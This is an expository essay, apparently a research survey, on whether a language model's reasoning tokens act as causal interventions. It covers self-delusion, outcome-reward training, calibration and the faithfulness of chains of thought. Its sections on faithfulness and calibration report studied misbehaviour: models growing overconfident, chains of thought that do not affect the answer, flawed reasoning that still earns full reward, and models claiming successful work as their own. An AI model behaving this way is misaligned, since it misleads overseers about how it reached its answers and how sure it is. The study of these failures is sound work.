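Whether the model intervenes at every token or never depends on whether we place it outside the system or count it as part of the system. Either way, the probability of a right answer given the same prefix and token is the same. Huber argues more generally, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, that we can regard the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. For a language model, the conditions we need are the prefix and the weights, and whoever runs the model has access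 to both.

### When the sampler stops experimenting

The result covers only tokens with a positive probability. In principle this includes the whole vocabulary, because the network's last step never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. In practice, as Chatzi and colleagues note, many programs sample only from the likeliest tokens, keeping either a fixed number of them or as many as it takes to reach a certain total probability. If a program has cut off "induction", no run will sample that word at that point, so P(R | y, h) is undefined. P(R | do(y), h) still has a value, but someone has to paste the word in to measure it.

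Deterministic decoding is the extreme case. If the program always writes the most likely token, every run from a given prefix writes the same one. The equality still holds for that token, but there are no runs with a different token to compare it with, as in a trial where every patient gets the drug. We could compare runs from other prefixes, where a different token was most likely, but then the prefixes would differ as well as the tokens.

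A low temperature has nearly the same effect. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.98 and 0.02. If we sample 16 outputs, as DeepSeek did for each question, we can expect about six to contain the less likely token at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, most batches of 16 would not contain it.

So apart from adding variety to the writing, randomness lets us learn from a model's outputs what different choices would lead to. We couldn't do this if the model always made the choice that looked best.

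### What goes wrong without the prefix

If we don't condition on the prefix, observing a token and setting it can give opposite answers. In an invented example, a single token near the start decides whether a model reasons briefly or at length. Half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model tends to reason at length when a problem looks hard, so it does this on 20% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones. Long reasoning helps with both kinds.

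| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy problems | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard problems | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy in the records (seeing) | 78% | 51% |
| Accuracy if used on every problem (doing) | 60% | 67.5% |

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems. It reasons briefly on 400 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and gets 360 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 78%. It reasons at length on 100 easy problems and 400 hard ones, and gets 95 of the easy ones and 160 of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 51%. An analyst who saw only each output's length and reward would conclude that long reasoning lowers the model's accuracy by 27 percentage points.

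Now suppose somebody sets the token by hand so that the model reasons at length on every problem. It gets 475 of the 500 easy problems and 200 of the 500 hard ones right, or 67.5%. If the person instead sets the token so that the model reasons briefly on every problem, it gets 450 easy problems and 150 hard ones right, or 60%. Long reasoning therefore raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. It looked harmful because difficulty is a confounder that makes long reasoning more likely and a right answer less likely.

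In symbols, seeing weights each kind of problem by how common it is among the problems that got long reasoning,

P(R | long) = Σ P(R | long, difficulty) × P(difficulty | long),

whereas doing weights it by how common it is overall,

P(R | do(long)) = Σ P(R | long, difficulty) × P(difficulty).

Both formulas use the accuracies in the first two rows of the table. Among the easy problems, and among the hard ones, observing a token and setting it by intervention give the same accuracy. The prefix includes the problem, so fixing the prefix also fixes the difficulty.

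Fixing the question is not enough if the choice comes later in the text. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at one problem, half might start well and half with a slip. After a slip, the model tends to check its work, which makes the output longer. We can relabel the rows of the table as "attempts that start well" and "attempts that start with a slip" and keep the same numbers. Long attempts would then succeed less often than short ones, even though checking helps. To measure that benefit correctly, we also need to fix the prefix up to the point where the model chose to check its work, including the slip.

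We also can't pool outputs from different versions of a model to estimate the effect of reasoning length. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) draw causal graphs in which the language model is a possible common cause of everything it writes. This doesn't confound the estimate while the weights stay the same, because a cause that never varies can't produce a correlation. But outcome-reward training changes the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew longer as training made it more accurate. If we pooled all of those outputs, the longer ones would probably be right more often, even if length had no effect. This would make long reasoning look better than it is, which is the opposite of the bias from difficulty.

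We can sometimes learn very little from even a correct average over many prefixes, because the same token can do different things after different prefixes. Pona and colleagues describe a text adventure in which the player types the number of an option. Typing "2" means hiding when the player is in a forest with a bear, but facing the lion when the player is in a jungle with one. We could correctly calculate how typing "2" affects survival on average across both scenes, but players shouldn't use that average to choose an option.

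## Does the model treat its own words as acts or as evidence?

When a model samples the text, observing a given prefix and setting it by intervention lead to the same predictions about what comes next. But pretraining fits the model's predictions to text that people wrote, and people often know things they don't write down. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that, as a result, even a perfect predictor of other people's actions can go wrong when it starts to act, because it takes its own actions as evidence about the world. They call this mistake self-delusion.

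### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A predictor learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. So the predictor correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert moves, and correctly predicts a prize with probability 1 once the expert opens box 1.

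Now suppose the predictor chooses a box itself by sampling from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. In the records, every "opens box 1" and every "opens box 2" is followed by a prize, so whichever box it picks, it again predicts a prize with probability 1. But a coin toss finds the prize only half the time, so the correct probability is 1/2.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what is inside. θ is a confounder, because it determines both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. If we treat the choice as something we saw,

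P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1,

because the expert opens a only when the prize is there. If we treat the choice as something we did, it tells us nothing about θ, so we keep the original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2.

The same difference affects what the agent should conclude about θ after looking inside. Leaving out the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the two answers are

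P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The do-operator removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened a if the prize were in θ. It keeps the last factor, so the agent can still learn from what it finds. If the agent opens box 1 and sees a frog, the formula with do(a) correctly puts the prize in box 2. Without do(a), the formula gives both boxes a probability of zero, because the expert never found a frog.

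### Why bad results may not correct the mistake

Ortega and colleagues tested whether an agent recovers from this mistake once it sees enough results. They used a simulated gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best plays 20 rounds and sees the result of every pull.

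When the imitator treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first, and in all three runs it chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if that arm is the best one, and a pull of arm 3 is three times as likely to pay nothing if another arm is best. After pulling arm 3 and winning nothing, an imitator that treats both the pull and the result as evidence will double its odds on arm 3 relative to any other arm. Its chance of pulling arm 3 again rises from 20% to about 27%. If it treats only the result as evidence, the chance falls to about 14%.

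### The same mistake in a line of reasoning

In the version for language models, a user types the first word of a text, the model writes the second, the user types the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. The hidden variable is anything the human writers knew or intended but did not write down. Only the user's words are evidence about it. The model should therefore use P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), but pretraining teaches it P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃). Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text so far now names Maxwell as the author, and the model may go on to defend the guess.

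The same thing can happen with a step in a proof, such as "so n must be even". Suppose 98% of such sentences in published proofs are true, because the writers checked them on scratch paper. A model that can't tell whether n is even or odd might write "even" half the time and "odd" half the time. Either way, it will predict the next words as if the statement had a 98% chance of being true, when the chance was only 50%.

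Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the context already reveals the hidden variable. If the boxes were glass, the imitator would see the prize and open the right box, just as the expert does. When the context reveals nearly everything, the error is small, and they think this is true of many practical tasks.

Mathematics isn't always one of them. The problem itself determines whether n is even, but a reader who can't do the working still won't know. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that an answer is already right or wrong once a model has given it, but that a predictor with limited computation can still be uncertain which. If a network can't work out whether n is even while computing a single token, the answer is as hidden from it as the prize.

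This also suggests a way that chain of thought could help without any reward. If the model writes out the working first, the prefix contains what the human author had on scratch paper, and "n must be even" follows from the visible text. However, no amount of working can reveal who wrote a research paper.

### Correction from an expert

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent act during training and ask the expert what they would have done. At each step, the agent gives a probability to every action the expert might take, then samples its own action. The expert, who knows θ, names the right action, and the training program penalises the agent by −log of the probability it gave to that action. But the game continues from the agent's action, even if it was a bad one. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the penalty depends on an action that nobody took.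 The agent also predicts what it will observe, and the program scores those predictions against what happens.

This works because the agent chooses without knowing θ, so its choices contain no information about θ. Over many games, the prize is in box 1 half the time when the agent opens box 1, and ordinary training on those games moves its prediction to 1/2. With the gambling machine, the expert will name arm 3 in only about 14% of the games that began with an unsuccessful pull of arm 3. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough agent ends up with the probabilities that treat its past actions as interventions, even if nobody programs the do-operator into it.

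Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recorded game, but the agent picks box 2. The record doesn't show what would happen next. The trainer could switch to a record that starts with box 2, but the prize was in box 2 in all of those games, which is why the expert opened it. More records would have the same problem. To learn from them, the agent would need assumptions about what the expert might have known, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to supply these.

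An older method called DAgger also has an expert correct a learner in situations the learner got itself into. It addresses a different problem, in which a learner's small errors can lead it into situations the demonstrations rarely cover. A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would have little need for DAgger, but it would still open box 1 and treat its own choice as evidence that the box held a prize.

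### A score in place of the expert

Outcome-reward training has no expert, but it makes the model continue from its own words. Ortega and colleagues did not analyse it, so we can only infer whether it corrects self-delusion. Suppose a new rule in the game lets the agent look under the lid before it opens a box. A deluded agent has no reason to look, because it is already certain of the prize. But an agent wins every time if it looks and half the time if it doesn't, so rewarding wins will make looking more common. Checking a guess in a chain of thought is like looking under the lid. If outputs that check "n must be even" reach the right answer more often, training will make the model more likely to check that sentence after writing it.

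The reward gives the model much less information than an expert who names the right action at every step, because it is only one number for the whole output. It can also favour only continuations the model has already produced. If all 16 outputs for a question are wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing about what it should have written.

Still, a score can be enough in principle. Douglas and colleagues analyse a procedure that resembles outcome-reward training, in which the model repeatedly plays many games and is retrained on the ones it won. They prove that this leads to the best possible policy in games of limited length where the player can see the whole state, as long as the model initially gives every action some probability.

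In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and starting with a diamond but later choosing a heart loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who start with one later choose a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although after doing so it would always choose the other two diamonds. It makes its first choice as if a random player were going to finish the game. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins makes it start with a diamond 1/2 of the time, then 2/3, then 4/5. A language model could similarly avoid a method that most writers get wrong, even if it would use the method correctly.

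Douglas and colleagues also tested a case with a hidden variable. A padlock has 15 switches, and the correct setting of five of them changes from game to game. The experts in the training data always know the correct setting. A small transformer trained on their games learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such. The gap between its predictions and the true results fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure, while its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

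In that experiment, the model learned to predict text that included the result. In outcome-reward training, the reward never appears in the text, so nothing directly trains the model to predict it. If the agent in the box game can't look under the lid, "the prize is certainly in box 1" earns the same reward as "I am guessing box 1". So we should expect outcome rewards to improve what a model does after a guess more than they improve its estimate of whether the guess was right.

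### Recovering from mistakes

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and stated that the answer was 3. In the other, the statement was at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrects 90% of the errors in a user's message would correct only 32% of the same errors in its own reply. These models could correct the errors, but usually continued as if they were true.

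Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached the right answer 91% of the time after an error in its own reply, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model without the reasoning training. But V3 reached 90% when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. So the training may mostly have taught R1 when to use an ability that V3 already had.

Models can also learn this without rewards. Tsui removed 76% of the blind spot in a small Llama model by training it to imitate 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained corrections. This doesn't contradict what Ortega and colleagues found about demonstrations, because the examples came from reasoning models and showed what those models did after their own guesses, not what an expert with hidden knowledge did.

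In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole passages of bad reasoning into models' chains of thought. They mainly tested five models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. When asked, most of the models could identify a passage as being about a different question. But when the same passage appeared in their own reasoning, they tended to continue from it, and their accuracy fell sharply. The larger models were worse than the smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages. The pattern was similar in EXAONE Deep, a family of models trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation alone doesn't explain it.

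Tsui compares an error in the model's reply with the same error in the user's message, while Yang and colleagues compare reasoning that contains a bad passage with reasoning that doesn't. A model can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. On Tsui's set of real errors taken from model-written solutions, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was right 66% of the time after an error in its own reply and 63% after one in the user's message. It did no worse when the error was in its own reply, but it still got about a third of the problems wrong.

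Both studies also attributed to the model words it hadn't written, whereas outcome-reward training gives a model practice with the mistakes it tends to make itself. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have had the knowledge to catch more, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty with natural errors may be that the model doesn't know enough to recognize them.

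### Knowing when it is guessing

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards only for right answers and tested its calibration. The questions required facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on these questions, but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions.

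The improvement on the training task is less impressive than it looks. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain has a gap of exactly 0.37. On the other sets, the trained model was right 54% of the time, so always claiming to be certain would give the observed gap of 0.46. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. So it probably claimed to be certain, or nearly certain, almost every time.

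Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model had to state its confidence q, and its reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the box game, an agent that claims certainty would earn 0 on average under this rule, and one that says 1/2 would earn 1/4. The new reward therefore teaches the figure that the do-operator gives. It reduced the gap to 0.03 on the training task and 0.21 elsewhere, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task.

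*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding only right answers made a model overconfident. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 during training, and its overconfidence on AIME problems increased. Nothing in the reward discourages a model from becoming too certain. Ma, Wen and colleagues go too far in arguing that the reward makes overconfidence unavoidable because the best policy puts all its probability on a single right output. A policy that divides its probability among several right outputs earns just as much. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that developers have to train for calibration separately.

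Some evidence suggests that reasoning itself improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than other models, and that their calibration improves as the chain of thought goes on. Models without reasoning training also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow, careful reasoning, so the benefit seems to come from writing the reasoning rather than from having been rewarded for it in training.

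Longer reasoning can also make calibration worse. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. Its average overconfidence rose from 6% to 21% as its reasoning allowance rose from 0 to 384 tokens. This may be because the experts based their confidence on evidence they had reviewed, which the model couldn't recover by writing more.

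The probabilities of the answer tokens are not a reliable guide either. Damani and colleagues found that the model had usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, which inflated these probabilities. Once the prefix contains "so the answer is 12", the network will give "12" a high probability as the final answer, whether or not it is right. This probability is a good predictor of what the model will write, but it looks like confidence in the mathematics.

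### Telling its own words from inserted ones

To treat its own words as acts, a model must be able to distinguish them from other text. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain keeps track of its own movements. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the senses, which may be why we can't tickle ourselves. In an ordinary chain of thought, a model could identify its own words by position, because it wrote everything after the prompt. This stops working if somebody edits the reasoning.

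G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models react differently to their own text than to other models' text. They gave each of five chat models its own and the others' replies to the same 20 questions and measured entropy, or how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own replies. A Llama model that had only been pretrained showed no such difference.

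They also tested OLMo-3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The difference first appeared after training on example replies, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between replies, it also appeared when the text was elsewhere. Outcome-reward training then widened the difference but wasn't necessary for it.

Lower entropy may only reflect that the model has already settled on what to write, so it doesn't mean the model is more confident that its text is true. When G. and Lindsey asked a chat model to think of a food, it had usually settled on one before writing the first word. If they inserted an opening about haggis instead, its entropy rose.

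Asking models directly whether they wrote a passage gives mixed results. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference, such as indie games over blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But when models were simply asked to continue an edited conversation, they almost never mentioned the edit. Some returned to their usual preference without identifying the text as inserted.

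The models also relied on clues that have little to do with authorship, such as writing style and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Success would be a poor way to tell acts from evidence in a chain of thought, because the outcome usually isn't known while the model is still reasoning.

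## What does the reasoning act on, and does it change the answer?

The effect of a reasoning token depends mostly on the same language model that wrote it, and this limits what the token can act on. By contrast, the effect of a drug depends on the patient's body, which the prescribing doctor only partly understands.

### The state is the text so far

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation this way. The state is everything in the context window, the action is the next token, and the transition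 adds that token to the end of the context. The reward is zero until the text is complete.

In most applications of reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn the transition rule by acting. A robot, for example, may need to push a box several times to learn how far it slides. In text generation, the transition rule is already known, because programmers wrote it and it never varies. It is still uncertain what the model will write later and whether its answer will match the answer key. Reasoning can affect whether they match only by influencing what the model writes, since it can't change the key.

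Chan and colleagues also describe a coarser version, in which the prompt is the state and the whole output is one action. This suits outcome rewards, but under this description the reasoning cannot act on anything before the answer, since both are parts of the same action. To ask what the reasoning does, we need a description that separates it from the answer.

### Why an ideal agent would never think

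*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines a formal model called a thought Markov decision process. The agent has an outside state s and a thought state τ, and its policy depends on both. At each step it chooses either an ordinary action, which can change s and earn a reward but doesn't change τ, or a thought action, which changes only τ and earns no reward.

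For a language model, s is the question plus whatever part of the output the checker reads, and τ is the reasoning, which the checker ignores. The same token can be either kind of action. "12" is a thought action in the middle of the reasoning and an ordinary action in the final answer. (DeepSeek-R1's small reward for reasoning in one language breaks the definition slightly.)

Hanna and Corrado then prove something that looks absurd at first, which is that an optimal policy never thinks. They multiply future rewards by a discount γ for every step of delay, including steps spent thinking. Suppose an optimal policy took k thought actions, arrived in thought state τ*, and only then took an ordinary action. Its value at the start would be

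v(s, τ) = γᵏ v(s, τ*).

A policy that thinks before taking an ordinary action isn't optimal, because it could do better by taking that action immediately. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three thoughts before an action worth 1 reduce its value to about 0.73. The proof depends on this discounting. If γ = 1, as Chan and colleagues usually assume, thinking doesn't reduce the action's value, and the argument shows only that an optimal policy gains nothing from thinking.

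The result is less strange given that an optimal policy would already have the right answer to every question, as if it had memorised a table of all possible sums. Thinking therefore helps only an agent whose immediate answers could be better, such as a real network that may be unable to add five numbers in the computation for a single token.

So when would training lead such an agent to think? Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, the textbook procedure that most reinforcement learning methods approximate. It calculates how well the current policy does from every state. Then, in each state, it switches to the action with the highest value, on the assumption that the agent will follow its old policy afterwards. A thought that leads from τ to τ′ is worth γ v(s, τ′). Their theorem is that if the procedure replaces an ordinary action with this thought, then

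v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ).

The procedure picks the thought only if γ v(s, τ′) is higher than the value of every ordinary action, including the one the old policy would have taken, which is worth v(s, τ). Training therefore selects a thought only when it moves the agent to a state from which its existing policy does better. If a model would earn 0.3 on average by answering now and 0.6 after writing a certain thought, the thought is worth 0.54 at γ = 0.9, so the model should write it unless some other immediate answer is worth more.

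They illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states, and initially it walks away from the goal in one and towards it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the bad thought state switches to the good one and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when the goal is close. After ten, it never thinks. Thinking helped only while the agent acted better in one thought state than in the other.

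### Partial sums and letters on a grid

The theorem requires that some thoughts improve what a model does next. Hanna and Corrado checked this by asking 11 language models to add five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt contained only the problem. The other also contained the correct partial sums, so the model only had to add the last number. Accuracy rose for every model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from about 5% to 96%, and Llama-2-7b went from 0% to 49%.

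This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves. It shows that a model does much better in the right thought state, but not that it would reach that state on its own. The researchers had also done three of the four additions for it. If Qwen2.5-7B got each addition right 96% of the time, it would get all four right about 85% of the time, so its own reasoning would probably help too. Hanna and Corrado did not go on to train these models with rewards.

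Hanna and Corrado did train a much smaller agent on a five-by-five grid, where it could move in four directions or write one of three letters. The letters had no effect on the grid. The agent first learned by imitating another agent that wrote A before walking to the lower right corner and B before walking to the upper left, and that sometimes changed its destination on the way. The researchers then rewarded it for a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

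The agent learned to write A, walk to the first corner, write B, and walk to the second. An otherwise identical agent that couldn't write letters learned far more slowly. It had to trigger its old habits in other ways, such as moving down two or three times in a row, after which it tended to keep going. Agents that hadn't had the imitation training never learned the task, whether or not they could write letters.

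Writing A affected only the agent. If the imitation training had paired A with the upper left corner, the agent would have had to learn to write B first, even though the grid would have been the same. A chain of thought similarly acts on the model's own later behaviour, and pretraining largely determines which words lead to which behaviour.

### Early tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning

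A token can be an intervention without changing the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written before an answer didn't necessarily cause it. The model might have selected the answer as soon as it processed the question.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses Pearl's mediation analysis to separate the question's direct causal effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had already tried simpler tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut its reasoning short and made it answer, or inserted a mistake and let it continue. On ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

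This is roughly what we would expect from Hanna and Corrado's theorem. Without reasoning, the model got 96% of the easier ARC science questions right, so it had little to gain from reasoning about them, but it got only 28% of the algebra problems right. Reasoning that often changes the answer doesn't necessarily improve it, however. On LogiQA, a test taken from Chinese civil service examinations, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

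### Training can raise accuracy while the reasoning stops mattering

These older models hadn't had outcome-reward training, which might be expected to make a model rely on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a chain of thought of T tokens after each token k in turn and forced the model to answer. If p_k is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T is the probability after the full reasoning, the causal importance of the reasoning is

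CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not giving it. The divergence is zero when p_k equals p_T and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1.

The score depends on how late the answer settles as well as on how much the reasoning changes it. Suppose the probability stays at 5% until token 80 of 100 and then jumps to 95%. The first 79 cuts each add a large term, and the rest add nothing. If the jump came at token 20, the score would be about a quarter as high, even though the reasoning changed the answer just as much.

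Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks separately. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers, and included small sudokus, rotating a grid of numbers and counting the ones in a binary number. Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Tasks that started with a low score tended to finish with one. In the most extreme case they report, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up with "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, as its entire chain of thought.

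They conclude from scores near zero that the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began reasoning. A model that was as undecided at the end as at the beginning could also score near zero, and in that case too the reasoning would have had little effect.

A second experiment supports this conclusion without cutting any text. Yu and colleagues trained new copies of the model to answer immediately. They also tested whether the reasoning contained enough to reach each answer by having another model, GPT-4o mini, try to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, models trained to reason ended up about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than those trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, they ended up 18 points more accurate. The model had learned from the rewards to solve some puzzles without using its reasoning,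 as Hanna and Corrado's agent eventually learned to do in the corridor.

Causal importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all 40 tasks, changes in accuracy and causal importance were not significantly correlated. The researchers also trained the model on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51.

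Reasoning that affects the answer can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues print an example of a model's reasoning after training, on a MATH problem that asks for the area of a region. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the model describes it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. That triangle also has an area of 4.5, so the answer would earn the full reward.

They found two ways to restore causal importance. One was to have the model imitate good reasoning before the reward training began. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they used reasoning by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, without the final answers. Two or eight examples raised the final score from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.28, and 64 examples raised it to about 0.4. Accuracy also improved with more examples, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. This fits Hanna and Corrado's claim that whether a model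 learns to think depends on what it can already do when the rewards start. Rewards can only strengthen the model's reasoning if some of it already leads to better answers.

The other remedy added the causal importance score to the reward. The reasoning then had more effect on the answer and contained more concrete steps, but accuracy stayed about the same. This kind of reward can train a model to reach its answer only after reasoning, even on a puzzle it could have solved without it.

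These models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and wrote at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, mostly on puzzles. The results show that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make the reasoning affect the answer, but we can't infer from them how often a much larger model's reasoning has no effect.

### Finding the steps that matter

Other researchers have found clear effects, especially on problems that a model can't solve immediately. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained simple decoders to read the value of A from the network's internal activity. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best decoder was right only 18% of the time. During the reasoning, this rose to at least 97%. The researchers could change the model's final answer by replacing its internal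 activity over the reasoning with activity from another problem. Replacing the activity over the question, after the reasoning was complete, didn't change the answer.

When reasoning is longer, its effect on the answer is often concentrated at one point. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and recorded how confident the model was in its answer. They kept only cases where reasoning made a large difference. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call this jump the commitment boundary. On average, it came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end, and Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens.

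Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model could still read the intact first part when the errors came later, but had no intact later part when the errors came first. Altering half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of cases, so the model was still reading that text, although Scalena and colleagues describe it as having little or no influence.

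In much of this later text, the model checks its work. A check that finds no error doesn't change the answer, but it could have done so in a run where the model had made a mistake.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of a step by letting the model continue 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after it. The difference in how often the model reached a given answer is what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of the step:

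A(h, step) = P(answer | h, step) − P(answer | h),

where h is the prefix. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected a mistake and checked its work, in nearly the same words. The first check had no effect. The second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Only about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off probably changed the result by more than 10 percentage points, and the proportion was even lower with the mode on. But most responses to AIME problems contained at least one such step, and responses to easier problems contained fewer. The 10-point threshold also misses effects that build up slowly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions with a misleading hint in the prompt, then moved its reasoning to a prompt without the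 hint. The more reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sharp rise at any one sentence.

### Why cutting, editing and resampling disagree

A model's reasoning can look essential in one test and useless in another, depending on what each test compares it with. Suppose a model always adds five numbers by first writing the correct partial sums, and nearly always gets the right answer. If someone removes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, it will usually be wrong. The partial sums look essential here because the test compares reasoning with no reasoning.

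Suppose someone changes the first partial sum to a wrong number. If the model builds on it, the answer will be wrong. If the model redoes the addition correctly, the answer will be right and the partial sum will seem not to have mattered. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found this kind of recovery in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They made seven kinds of edits to the reasoning of nine models, on problems all the models could solve, and the models usually still reached the right answer. After one edit inserted a passage about the American government's power to end slavery, the model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. The edit didn't change the answer because the model wrote more reasoning to correct for it.

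Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The reworded text contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait", and the models continued in the same confident style. So an edit can affect the answer through the text's style as well as its content.

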